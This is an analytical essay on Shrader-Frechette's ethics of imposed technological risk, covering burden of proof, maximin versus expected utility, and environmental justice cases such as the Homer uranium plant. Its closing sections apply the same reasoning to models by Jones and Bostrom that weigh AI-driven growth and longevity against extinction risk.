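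Frankena's condition is incomplete without a baseline for measuring the gain. Suppose a chemical plant brings a poor town three hundred jobs and some additional cancers. The residents may be better off than they would be with no plant, yet worse off than with a plant that had better filters. The company will prefer the first comparison. Shrader-Frechette needs to compare the plant with the safest one the company could reasonably build, because otherwise her condition would excuse almost any dangerous plant in a place with high unemployment.

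Shrader-Frechette applies a different and harder test to the claim that dangerous technologies serve everyone by making the economy more efficient. She says efficiency serves everyone's interest only if it promotes equality in the long run, and she denies that it does. Over thirty-five years the American standard of living had risen, but the poorest fifth of Americans still received 5 percent of the wealth and the richest fifth still held 41 percent. These figures are a poor answer to someone who relies on Frankena, since people with a constant share of a growing total have more than before. It would have been enough to reply that a rise in the national average doesn't show that the people living beside the plant gained more than they lost.

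### Two ways to be wrong about a technology

Shrader-Frechette restates the burden of proof in statistical terms. Researchers testing whether a chemical is dangerous usually start with the null hypothesis that it is harmless, and they reject this hypothesis only if their data would be very unlikely if it were true. Rejecting it when the chemical is harmless is a type I error, and keeping it when the chemical is harmful is a type II error. The philosopher C. West Churchman called the chances of these two errors the producer's risk and the consumer's risk, and Shrader-Frechette calls them industry risk and public risk.

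| | The technology is safe | The technology is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Society rejects it** | Type I error (industry risk) | Correct decision |
| **Society uses it** | Correct decision | Type II error (public risk) |

Researchers commonly limit the chance of a type I error to 5 percent or 1 percent. A stricter test gives fewer false alarms, but with the same amount of data it also misses more real dangers. Better data can reduce both errors, but a regulator who must decide before the data arrive has to choose which error to risk.

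In one sentence in the ninth chapter of *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette uses "false positive" to mean judging an unsafe technology acceptable. A few pages earlier she uses the term correctly, to mean finding an effect that doesn't exist. Accepting an unsafe technology is a false negative, and her argument makes clear that this is the error she wants to reduce.

She thinks most risk assessors instead protect industry first. Many work closely with the industry they assess and sympathise with it. Nobody can identify every hazard of a new technology, and assessors usually treat the risk from unidentified hazards as zero. This makes a technology look safer than it is, even when the assessor is honest.

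### The analogies with science and criminal trials

Scientists have a legitimate reason to avoid type I errors. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan observed that a scientist usually thinks it worse to accept a falsehood than to miss a truth. Other researchers will build on a mistaken discovery, whereas a later study can still find an effect that an earlier one missed.

Shrader-Frechette accepts this caution in pure science but denies that it should govern decisions about public safety, which have to meet ethical and legal obligations as well as standards of evidence. Scientists can leave a theory unsettled until the next study, but people breathing a chemical may be harmed in the meantime. Her distinction also explains how a toxicologist can reasonably say that nobody has yet shown that the chemical causes cancer, while a regulator looking at the same results can reasonably restrict it.

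Criminal courts also prefer one kind of error, since they would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A manufacturer might ask for the same presumption of innocence. Shrader-Frechette answers that the criminal law protects the accused because he is the most vulnerable party and could lose his liberty or his life. When a company imposes a risk, the vulnerable party is the public, which has less money and information and struggles to prove what made anyone ill. She adds that civil courts, which hear claims for damages, favour neither error because they decide on what is more probable than not.

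In her 1997 reply to two critics, Shrader-Frechette warns that if people presume companies innocent and also deny that anyone can measure harm accurately, nobody could ever prove a company guilty. She compares this to fighting murder in a place where nobody ever finds a body.

Her answer on criminal trials relies on her claim that wrongly accepting a technology may kill members of the public, whereas the main losses to industry from wrongly rejecting one are economic. This is fair for a fungicide with a safe substitute but much less fair for a vaccine, because the patients who die when regulators wrongly reject it are also members of the public, and the term "industry risk" leaves them out. However, she gives public safety only prima facie priority and says that the benefits at stake can change the decision in a particular case.

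### Eight reasons to protect the public first

Shrader-Frechette counts at least eight reasons for reducing public risk before industry risk, though she doesn't number them. The first five on this list concern the kind of danger the public faces, and the last three concern who should decide:

1. Protecting people from harm matters more than giving them additional benefits, because they need safety in order to enjoy their other freedoms. She cites Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, who thought that government's main function was to protect people from suffering.
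2. The companies that make and use a technology receive most of its benefits, so they should bear most of its risks and costs.
3. The public has less money and information than industry, and officials often deny that a danger exists.
4. People have rights to bodily security and due process, and the law should therefore protect them from industrial decisions that threaten their health.
5. Some harms are incompensable, so nobody may impose them on people who haven't agreed.
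6. In a democracy, those who will bear a risk should have the power to accept or refuse it. She compares this to the demand for no taxation without representation, and to the consumer's right to make her own mistakes.
7. Experts who override the public's caution can't defend themselves as kindly paternalists. They want people to have less protection than they ask for, and largely for the benefit of industry.
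8. Managing a hazard requires the cooperation of laypeople, and ignoring them can lead to accidents and civil disobedience.

Her third reason has the best evidence. In Michigan, a toxic chemical called PBB accidentally got into cattle feed, and there was strong evidence of contamination by September 1973. Even the local newspapers printed no detailed articles about it for another two years, and the large Detroit papers didn't examine the crisis until four years after it was evident. A reporter would typically interview a farmer and then check his story with the Michigan Farm Bureau and the state's Department of Agriculture, both of which would deny it. Tens of thousands of animals died, and nine million people ate contaminated meat. The farmers knew something was wrong, but they had to convince officials who had little interest in finding out.

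Other reasons on the list are easier to doubt. Companies don't always receive most of the benefits. A household that depends on electricity may gain more from it than a shareholder in the utility does. The argument from unrest favours people who can organise an effective protest, who are seldom the poorest. Giving priority to preventing harm over providing benefits doesn't help when both choices are harmful. Chlorine in drinking water prevents deadly infections but can leave by-products that may cause cancer, so a city risks harming people whether or not it adds chlorine.

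### Coke ovens and one cancer per thousand residents

In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed standards for emissions from coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. The emissions cause lung cancer in steelworkers and in people who live near the mills. Risk assessors employed by the steel industry, working under a grant from the taxpayer-funded National Science Foundation, objected that the standards would cost a great deal and weaken the industry. They also argued that, by the agency's upper estimate, the most exposed residents would suffer one additional cancer per thousand people over their lifetimes, an increase of only 2 percent and too small for epidemiologists to detect.

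Shrader-Frechette replies that American regulators usually act on any risk above one death in a million, so the industry wanted to impose a risk a thousand times that limit. She points out that the assessors justified this by citing the industry's finances and said nothing about consent, compensation or fairness.

The second criticism is right, but the figure of a thousand is too high. The usual limit is one in a million *per year*, while the coke-oven figure covers a lifetime. Spread over seventy years, a risk of one in a thousand is about 14 in a million per year, so the most exposed residents faced up to about fourteen times the usual limit. The industry still owed them a justification, and under Frankena's condition, saving money on pollution controls doesn't count as one unless the residents also gained from it.

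She also calls it "simply false" that epidemiologists couldn't detect one additional cancer per thousand, arguing that they typically discover risks of one in a million. The industry's assessors were closer to the truth on this point. If one additional case is a 2 percent increase, about 50 in every thousand residents would develop the disease anyway. A study would have to follow roughly 750,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people for life to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 50 cases per thousand from 51 at the usual 5 percent significance level. Regulators extrapolate to get figures such as one in a million rather than counting cases.

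This correction helps her main argument. A study of a few thousand neighbours would very probably find nothing even if the agency's estimate were right, so steelmakers who were allowed to carry on until somebody detected the additional deaths could do so indefinitely. The people who died would be victims of a type II error that no affordable study could have prevented, which is a strong reason not to make the residents prove their case.

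### Asbestos plants in Mexico and banned pesticides

In the tenth chapter of *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette asks whether companies owe people in other countries the same protection as people at home. She writes that 300,000 to 400,000 of the million current and former asbestos workers in the United States are expected to die of occupational cancer. The government responded with new workplace standards and manufacturers developed cleaner methods, but some companies moved the older, dirtier methods abroad. Amatex, a Pennsylvania firm, closed its American plants and opened two just across the border in Mexico. Its workers there earned the minimum wage, wore no respirators and were not told about the danger. Asbestos waste clung to the fence and covered the dirt road that children took to school.

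American companies also exported pesticides that they couldn't sell at home. According to the US General Accounting Office, 20 percent of the country's pesticide exports were banned in the United States and another 9 percent weren't registered for use there. Shrader-Frechette estimates that pesticides kill about 49,000 people a year, many of them in developing countries. Her figure covers all pesticides, so it doesn't show how many of these deaths the banned exports caused.

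Defenders of the trade say that "a bloody loaf of bread is sometimes better than no loaf at all". A Mexican worker may prefer a dangerous job to none, and a hungry country may prefer contaminated food to famine. Shrader-Frechette replies that a larger benefit does not always justify a harm. She appeals to John Stuart Mill, who called security "the most vital of all interests", and argues that weighing benefits alone could justify sadism if the sadist enjoyed himself enough. She also argues that the hungry often don't get the food. Between 50 and 70 percent of the pesticides used in poor countries went onto crops for export, and cotton, which is not a food crop, received the most.

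The practical reply works against the pesticide companies, but it doesn't cover an Amatex worker whose wages did feed his family. How much he gained again depends on what his job is compared with. Cleaner methods already existed, so Amatex could have spent more and offered him a safer job. He had to choose between a bloody loaf and no loaf only because Amatex and its competitors hadn't offered safer work.

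A company might answer that if it alone pays for clean methods, its competitors will undercut it and put it out of business. Shrader-Frechette agrees that morality can't demand heroic sacrifice, so she puts much of the duty on governments, which can bind every competitor at once, and on consumers in rich countries, who can boycott the worst offenders. This is realistic, but it weakens her requirement. If Mexico has no asbestos rules and American consumers don't notice, nobody in particular has to provide the equal protection that the workers still have a right to.

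### The uranium plant near Homer, Louisiana

The fullest official test of these ideas in the United States concerned a uranium enrichment plant that Louisiana Energy Services wanted to build near Homer, in Claiborne Parish, and run under a thirty-year licence. The licensing board's decision, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Louisiana Energy Services, L.P* (1997), describes a 442-acre site between two small communities, Forest Grove and Center Springs. Together they had roughly 250 residents, about 97 percent of them Black. Freed slaves had founded Forest Grove at the end of the Civil War. Neither community had a shop, a school or a clinic, and some residents had to carry their water home. In the parish as a whole, 58 percent of Black residents lived below the poverty line, compared with 11 percent of white residents. The plant would also have displaced the road that joined the two communities.

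A local group, Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, opposed the licence. Robert Bullard, a sociologist who testified for the group, calculated the average share of Black residents within a mile of the candidate sites at each stage of the company's search. The share was 28 percent for the 78 sites first considered, 37 percent for the 37 left after the initial cuts, 65 percent for the last six, and 97 percent for the chosen site.

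A steady rise like this is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose the site because of race. Criteria that never mention race can have the same result. For instance, a rule that keeps a plant away from schools and hospitals tends to push it toward places too poor to have any. On 1 May 1997 the board ruled that the Commission's staff must thoroughly investigate whether racial discrimination had played a part in the site selection. It also ruled that the staff's environmental statement had dealt inadequately with the road and the effect on property values. It refused the licence, though the company could still amend its application.

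On appeal, Louisiana Energy Services (1997) argued that the board should not have explored the company's supposed racial motives, because this went beyond the complaint the board had agreed to hear. The Commission largely agreed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reverses Licensing Board Requirement for Staff Inquiry into Alleged Racial Discrimination* (1998). It held that such a "free-ranging inquiry" exceeded what environmental law and a 1994 presidential order on environmental justice required, but it upheld the rulings on the road and on property values. The Commission's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, dissented in part. She wanted the staff to check whether the siting criteria were reasonable and whether the company had applied them equitably, without concentrating on alleged racial motives. The company abandoned the project that year and later built its plant in New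 Mexico.

The board and the majority of the Commission disagreed about whether to look for a racist motive, but under Shrader-Frechette's principle the residents wouldn't have had to prove one. The company would have had to defend the unequal result whatever its motives were. American courts, by contrast, generally require people who claim a denial of equal protection to show that officials intended to discriminate, not just that the effect was unequal. This puts the burden on the residents to prove something that mainly the company would know. Jackson's proposal came closest to Shrader-Frechette's principle, because it would have meant examining the criteria themselves.

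The Commission's rules already gave Louisiana Energy Services the burden of proving its position on each disputed fact about its application by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the position was more likely true than not. But the disputed facts concerned matters such as safety, finance and environmental effects. No rule required the company to explain why these residents, rather than the people near 77 other sites, should live beside the plant.

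According to McShane's summary, Shrader-Frechette focuses on consent in her own discussion of the case. The company withheld information about its selection criteria, the risks and the alternatives, and the process left out residents of the communities most likely to be affected. These failures are easier to establish than a racist motive, and they would have been wrong even if the nearest residents had been rich and white.

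### Equal in what respect?

Wherever a uranium plant is built, its neighbours will face more danger than everyone else. The same is true of many useful but unwelcome facilities. *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?* (Been, 1993) lists homeless shelters and drug treatment centres alongside waste plants. Equal protection therefore can't mean that everyone bears an equal share of every hazard.

One alternative is to compare groups, as Walsh and Shrader-Frechette do in *Environmental Justice and Procedural Safeguards* for Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The US Department of Energy planned to expand the laboratory and claimed that the radiation would affect everyone in the area equally. Walsh and Shrader-Frechette reply that about 54 percent of the people within fifty miles belonged to minorities, so more minority than non-minority people would be at risk. They count a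 risk as disproportionate if each minority resident bears more of it than other residents do, or if more minority than non-minority residents bear it.

Counting residents in this way is a weak test because the result depends on which population one chooses for comparison, and the principle of prima facie political equality doesn't determine that choice. If everyone within fifty miles faced the same danger, minority residents would suffer 54 percent of the harm because they were 54 percent of the population there. That share is disproportionate compared with the minority share of the United States population, but not with that of New Mexico, where about half the population belonged to minorities.

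Walsh and Shrader-Frechette have much better evidence about danger to individuals. Contamination from the laboratory's air emissions falls with distance, and the laboratory's poorest neighbours lived closest. The department divided the surrounding area into sectors and compared those with many minority or poor residents with the rest. The innermost sectors were ten miles deep, so they grouped the families beside the fence with wealthier people further out. One critic complained that the sector boundaries split a Native American community, the Pueblo of San Ildefonso, into six parts, none of which met the criteria for low income. By the department's own estimates, one area near the laboratory with many poor and minority residents had the third-highest maximum individual dose of any population within fifty miles.

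Even measures of individual exposure can conceal large differences in risk. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette describes a study of a waste incinerator in which the greatest lifetime cancer risk to an individual varied a thousandfold. People also differ by a factor of more than 200 in their sensitivity to toxins. Combining these figures, she concludes that one person could bear a risk 100,000 times another's, even though both are counted in the same population average.

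Equality alone would also be a poor goal because, as McShane notes, a government could equalise pollution by making everybody suffer as much as the people who now suffer most. In a later article, Shrader-Frechette avoids this by asking society to "minimize and equalize" the burdens. The most defensible reading of her principle is that nobody should fall below a common standard of safety, measured for the people most at risk. It also requires anyone who wants to leave some people with more danger than others to give those people a justification they could accept. This reading would allow a plant near Homer, but only after the company had answered the residents' question about why it should be there.

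### What would meet the burden of proof?

Frankena's condition requires that everyone gain. The standard in Shrader-Frechette's 2007 article on human rights is easier to meet. She says that when a social order leaves people radically unequal in the protection of their rights, its defenders must excuse the inequality by showing at least one of three things: that it arose from a natural event and involved no injustice, that the victims receive adequate compensation for the threats to their rights, or that the alternatives would either fail to improve matters or be unworkable.

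These excuses don't fit well with her earlier work. Compensation can't excuse a death if death is an incompensable harm. The third excuse would permit what Frankena's condition forbids, because a community could lose badly from a plant that had no workable alternative. The excuses are still useful as questions, and Louisiana Energy Services would have had trouble answering each of them. The site was a human choice rather than a fact of nature, the environmental statement hadn't properly considered the loss in property values, and the company had begun with 78 possible locations.

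Shrader-Frechette is also vague about how certain the proof must be. If a developer only had to show that its technology was more likely safe than not, a technology with a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would pass. If the developer had to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt, as a prosecutor must prove guilt, hardly any new technology would pass. An AI developer's safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, has the same problem, because no one can judge whether the argument succeeds until someone has decided how convincing it must be.

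Her 2007 article argues that people deserve more stringent protection when a threat to their rights is more severe, more probable or more immediate, and that children deserve more than adults. She holds that pollution that never causes anything worse than a simple cough doesn't violate human rights. By this reasoning, a company that might give its neighbours a cough could meet its burden of proof with fairly ordinary evidence, while one that might kill them would need much stronger evidence. She leaves the exact thresholds to public deliberation about each case.

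The burden of proof becomes very heavy under uncertainty. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette argues that the facts that might justify an inequality are then unknown by definition, so it is hard to see how anyone could justify it on grounds of efficiency. Critics could fairly call this a ban on new technology, although developers can often reduce their uncertainty by testing a technology on a small scale with informed volunteers, keeping proper records of accidents, or paying for independent studies. Developers have good reason to do these things before exposing a town if they bear the burden of proof, but if they may proceed until somebody proves harm, they can benefit from not investigating the risks.

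## The view that expected benefits can justify imposed risk

If a regulator holds back a safe drug, some patients die whom it would have saved. Nobody imposed a risk on them and no accident record lists them, but their deaths matter as much as those an unsafe drug would have caused. Someone who decides by expected harms and benefits counts both kinds of death. For each option, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Economists call this total the option's expected utility, and she picks the option with the highest total. If that option imposes a risk, she thinks it right to impose it, whether or not everyone exposed has agreed.

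For decisions under uncertainty, Shrader-Frechette prefers maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The choice between maximin and maximising expected utility can settle a policy even when nobody disputes the facts. Shrader-Frechette describes two American studies of nuclear power that agreed on the probability and consequences of an accident. In one, the Ford Foundation and the Mitre Corporation maximised expected utility and favoured nuclear power, while in the other, the Union of Concerned Scientists applied maximin and opposed it.

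### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) criticises John Rawls's use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, to work out what a just society would be like. In Harsanyi's example, a woman can keep a dull job in New York or fly to Chicago for another. The worst outcome of staying is boredom and the worst outcome of flying is death, so under maximin she should stay, however safe the plane is and however much she wants the job. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi calls it "extremely irrational" to let an unlikely disaster govern a choice regardless of how unlikely it is.

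Shrader-Frechette objects that this is the wrong kind of example, because Harsanyi stipulates that a crash is very unlikely and so his traveller knows roughly what the odds are. She defends maximin only for decisions about other people's safety when the odds are unknown, and she agrees that expected utility is sometimes obviously the better rule when they are known.

Harsanyi thinks people's choices imply probabilities even when they decline to state any. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning were at least one half, even if you say you have no idea what it is. In the same way, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain. If that probability is unreasonably high, she can't defend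 her choice by saying she never stated one.

This is a good argument against treating maximin as a neutral response to ignorance, but it doesn't show that the probabilities implied by our choices are reliable. Someone who has to pick one of the two bets will pick one even if she knows nothing about the candidate. Her guess is harmless in Harsanyi's example, where she risks none of her own money, but a guess like that is a poor reason to expose a town to a chemical.

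Harsanyi also argues on moral grounds that a fair judge of social arrangements would choose as if she had an equal chance of being each person affected. If she is rational, she will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, because that gives her the best prospects. An imposed risk is then justified if she would accept it without knowing whether she would be a victim or a beneficiary. This gives everyone's interests the same weight, so Shrader-Frechette can't accuse Harsanyi of ignoring the people at risk.

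Harsanyi would also dispute the premise Shrader-Frechette's argument most depends on, that nobody may use some people merely as a means to other people's ends. Rawls thought that denying a badly off person resources because others would gain more from them treats him as a means. Harsanyi replies that treating someone as a means naturally refers to using his body or abilities to serve others without proper concern for him. By this standard, a factory that pollutes the air doesn't use its neighbours, since it would run just as well if they moved away. But Harsanyi was discussing people who are refused something they had no prior right to, such as a scarce medicine. The factory's neighbours already have healthy lungs and a right to keep them, so his reply doesn't apply to imposed risks without further argument.

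### Maximin when nobody knows the odds

Shrader-Frechette's more persuasive arguments for maximin are about errors made by the people who calculate risks. Experts told the public that X-raying feet to determine shoe size was harmless. Engineers designed the five emergency cooling systems of a reactor in Alabama to be independent, but a simple fire damaged all of them. Psychologists have found that trained scientists make the same intuitive errors about probability as everyone else. All these errors enter an expected-utility calculation. Maximin requires identifying the worst outcome, which is often easier than estimating how likely it is.

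Shrader-Frechette gives a numerical example of how Harsanyi's method can go wrong. If nobody knows whether reactor operators are careful, the method treats carelessness and care as equally likely. She scores an accident caused by careless operators at −200 and safe electricity at 250, so keeping the reactors scores 25, while closing them scores 20. If the real chance of carelessness is 60 percent, keeping them scores −20 and closing them scores 18. Closing them becomes the better choice once the chance of carelessness passes about 51 percent, and nobody can estimate human carelessness that precisely.

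Harsanyi could answer that a planner should use whatever evidence she has about the operators and count the full harm of a possible disaster. He also accepts that maximin leads to reasonable decisions when it agrees with expected utility. The two rules often agree when a precaution is cheap and the worst outcome is catastrophic. When critics object that guarding against worst cases is expensive, Shrader-Frechette replies that nobody can call the money wasted without knowing that the worst cases are improbable. This is a good reason for a wide margin of safety, but not for ignoring probabilities, since even a rough estimate can distinguish a one-in-ten danger from a one-in-a-million danger.

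Maximin also gives no way to choose between two options that could end in equally bad disasters. A country that refuses a new vaccine may suffer an epidemic, but the vaccine may turn out to have a lethal side effect. If those outcomes are equally bad, the only sensible way to choose is to compare how likely they are.

### Two societies

Shrader-Frechette argues against maximising average welfare by imagining two societies of a thousand people. In the first, 100 workers face great dangers and support everybody else. Each worker has a welfare of 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, and the other 900 people have 90 each, so the average is 81.1. In the second, everyone takes a turn at the dangerous work and has a welfare of 35. Harsanyi's rule favours the first society, with its permanent underclass, and maximin favours the second.

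She admits that her assumptions favor maximin here. Harsanyi could say that people who recoil from the first society don't really believe the numbers. Utility is supposed to include everything that makes a life good or bad, so if the workers' lives are wretched enough to outweigh the comfort of 900 others, their score should be lower. Each worker's score would have to fall as far as −460 for the averages to be equal.

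But one can reasonably accept the numbers and still prefer the second society. The 900 live well because the same 100 people are always in danger, and a high average doesn't explain why it should always be those 100. This is an objection to relying on the average, but only a weak argument for maximin. Suppose 999 people had a welfare of 90 and one had 34. Maximin would still rank a society in which everybody had 35 as better, though 999 people would lose 55 points each so that one person could gain a single point. Very few people would agree with that. The original example supports giving extra weight to the worst off, and it has little to do with uncertainty, because everyone's position in both societies is known from the start.

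### The gas leak

Shrader-Frechette's second example is a hypothetical toxic gas leak at a chemical plant in West Virginia. The night foreman can warn the sheriff, who will evacuate the town, or say nothing while a crew tries to repair the leak within half an hour. If he stays silent and the repair succeeds, he and the five other employees will each get a $25,000 bonus for avoiding bad publicity. If he stays silent and the repair fails, ten residents of a nearby nursing home will die. All six employees will lose their jobs if the repair fails, whether or not he warns the sheriff.

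The foreman doesn't know the odds, so he gives success and failure an equal chance and scores the outcomes like this:

| | The repair succeeds | The repair fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He warns the sheriff** | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| **He says nothing** | 38 | −16 | 11 |

Silence has an expected value of 0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × (−16) = 11, and a warning has an expected value of 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, so the person maximizing expected value says nothing. The plant's safety engineer uses maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is −16 for silence and 4 for a warning, so he wants to call the sheriff. The engineer is plainly right, and Shrader-Frechette concludes that maximin can be the better rule.

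The result depends entirely on the foreman's scores. If he had scored the deaths below −18 instead of at −16, warning the town would have had the higher expected utility. When the repair fails, the two options differ only in whether ten people die, and he values that difference at 20 points. When it succeeds, they differ in the bonuses and in whether the town has a fright, and he values that difference at 22. He has therefore valued six bonuses and sparing the town a fright above ten lives. Figures like these would produce a bad answer under either expected utility or maximin.

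Shrader-Frechette anticipates the objection that the foreman was merely selfish. She replies that he might have scored the outcomes honestly. He may have wanted to prevent a panic and found it hard to compare his life with those of old, sick people, especially if he would rather be dead than in their condition.

That is psychologically believable, but it doesn't answer Harsanyi, who says we must judge what happens to other people by their preferences, not our own. In his example, a dormitory serves a lot of fish, and whether this is fair to the students depends on whether they like fish. By Harsanyi's standard, the foreman has to ask how much the residents want to go on living, and whether he would stay silent if he were as likely to be one of them as one of the crew. If he ignores this, he has made a mistake even if he is honest.

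Her reply does reveal a practical danger, because the person who wants the bonus also fills in the numbers, and nobody in the nursing home has a chance to correct them. Shrader-Frechette's own reasons for calling the sheriff are that federal regulations require it, the company promised it in its lease, and the residents have a right to know. None of these reasons depends on maximin, and all of them would hold even if the leak were very likely to be repaired. The example is best read as an argument for telling people about a danger and letting them have a say.

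### People harmed by precaution

Critics of strict safety rules point out that a rule against one danger often creates another. Cross, in *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values* (1997), argues that this regularly happens when regulators respond to public fears, and that poor people suffer most. Under pressure from environmentalists, American growers replaced long-lasting pesticides such as DDT with ones that break down quickly but are more poisonous to the people who spray them. Deaths among farmworkers, who were mostly not white, then rose sharply. Cross also criticizes the ban on ethylene dibromide, the fungicide that Shrader-Frechette uses to show the harm of regulating too slowly. He thinks the danger to consumers was imaginary and that the ban left farmworkers handling worse substitutes.

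He adds that companies pass on the cost of regulation through higher prices, lower wages and lost jobs, which burdens the poor more than a typical sales tax does. He also distrusts the "dread" that makes people fear a new technology more than its death rate would suggest, because it resembles the fear of unfamiliar people. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who would respect the public's judgements about risk if they were "both reflective and informed", and suspects that few of them are.

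The farmworkers are a serious problem for any rule applied to one hazard at a time, but less so for Shrader-Frechette's equality principle. Someone has imposed a risk on them, and the principle requires a justification for the substitute as well as for the original chemical. Some of Cross's other evidence supports her, such as his report that minority areas wait longer for hazardous waste to be cleaned up. He has a stronger case where a technology that would save lives goes unused and nothing replaces it. The people who die for lack of it have no polluter to blame, and a procedure based on the consent of those exposed to a risk gives them no obvious say.

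### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI would make consumption grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but would carry a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long society should keep using it. He says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

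Jones supposes that each further year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of losing the whole value of life. He compares the two by dividing the value of a year of life by a year's consumption. In the United States, the usual estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. A 1 percent risk is then an expected loss of about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so AI is worth starting. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. Society should stop when the ratio reaches 10, because the expected loss from another year's risk then equals the gain from another year's growth.

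How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. At 2 or more, welfare approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
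| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, society shouldn't use AI at all, at any of these three levels of risk aversion, because the ratio should then rise no higher than 5 and it is already 6. Whether a planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or no chance at all therefore depends on a difference in yearly risk that nobody knows how to measure, as Jones himself points out. Shrader-Frechette's reactor example raises much the same problem, though here the lives of everyone on Earth are at stake.

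Even limitless wealth doesn't justify much risk if welfare has an upper limit. In Jones's formula, with risk aversion set at 2, an average American's welfare is 6 today and the upper limit is 7. Infinite consumption would therefore justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven, or about 14 percent.

Longer life can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. Someone who would never risk her life to become a billionaire might well risk it to cure a fatal disease. Jones concludes that AI could be worth large risks of extinction if it greatly reduced ordinary mortality, even for people who are cautious about money.

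One reply to Jones is that society could wait while the technology becomes safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the calculation to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported that, after he corrected a coding error, his results favor pausing under some assumptions where the original results had not. Another reply is that no single planner exists. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a further extension, assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, but calls this "a big if".

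Modeling the choice as one planner's decision also hides disagreements about how much risk is worth taking. Jones observes that poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk for it than rich people would. By his formula, at a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone who consumes half the American average would want to use AI for about eleven years and would accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average wouldn't want to use it at all. The planner's decision to accept a 4 percent chance would apply to both people, although it is less risk than the first would take and more than the second would.

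### Bostrom's operation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, has since made the case for accepting them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds an AI far more capable than humans, everyone will die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that everyone will die anyway if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

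His simplest calculation compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country is now, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

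The figure is so high mainly because Bostrom compares launching now with never launching, and because he assumes superintelligence would add so many years to people's lives. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would justify a risk of up to 33 percent. People would also disagree more about whether to take the risk. Someone with 5 years left would accept a risk of up to 80 percent to gain another 20, while a child with 75 years left would accept at most 21 percent.

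Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 percent risk when waiting would lower it. Most of his paper is about how long to wait, and he usually concludes that the wait should be a few years at most, but longer if the risk is high and safety research is making slow but real progress. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full use. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

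His own death toll can justify a long delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year is worthwhile if that reduces the chance that it kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If safety research could lower that chance from 20 percent to 10 percent, more of the people now alive would survive as long as the research took less than about fifteen years.

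The argument's most important limit, which Bostrom sets himself, is that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a footnote, he recalls his earlier finding that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that working out the best timing all things considered would require taking other important factors into account. The 97 percent figure therefore applies only within these limits, and it would be wrong to quote it as the risk that humanity ought to accept.

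Leaving future people out also makes decision-makers willing to take more risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which makes a similar calculation, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Like the foreman at the chemical plant, an ageing executive who hopes to live for centuries might sincerely believe that he is acting for everyone while choosing a risk that mainly suits people like himself.

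### A risk that one person refuses

The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's right to say no. A competent adult with heart disease may refuse an operation that would add ten years to her life expectancy, and the surgeon may not override her refusal because most patients would accept. Launching a superintelligence would impose its risks on eight billion people at once, and those who refused would have no way to opt out.

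But one person's refusal can lead to other people's deaths. Suppose a hundred people have the same fatal illness, and a doctor can treat either all of them or none. The treatment has a 90 percent chance of curing everyone and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone immediately. Ninety-nine of them want it, and one would rather live out the few months she has left. If she has a veto, the other ninety-nine will die of the illness, even though they wanted to take the risk. Harsanyi would give her wishes the same weight as anyone else's and treat them all. For Shrader-Frechette, the doctor needs her consent, however many of the others want the treatment.

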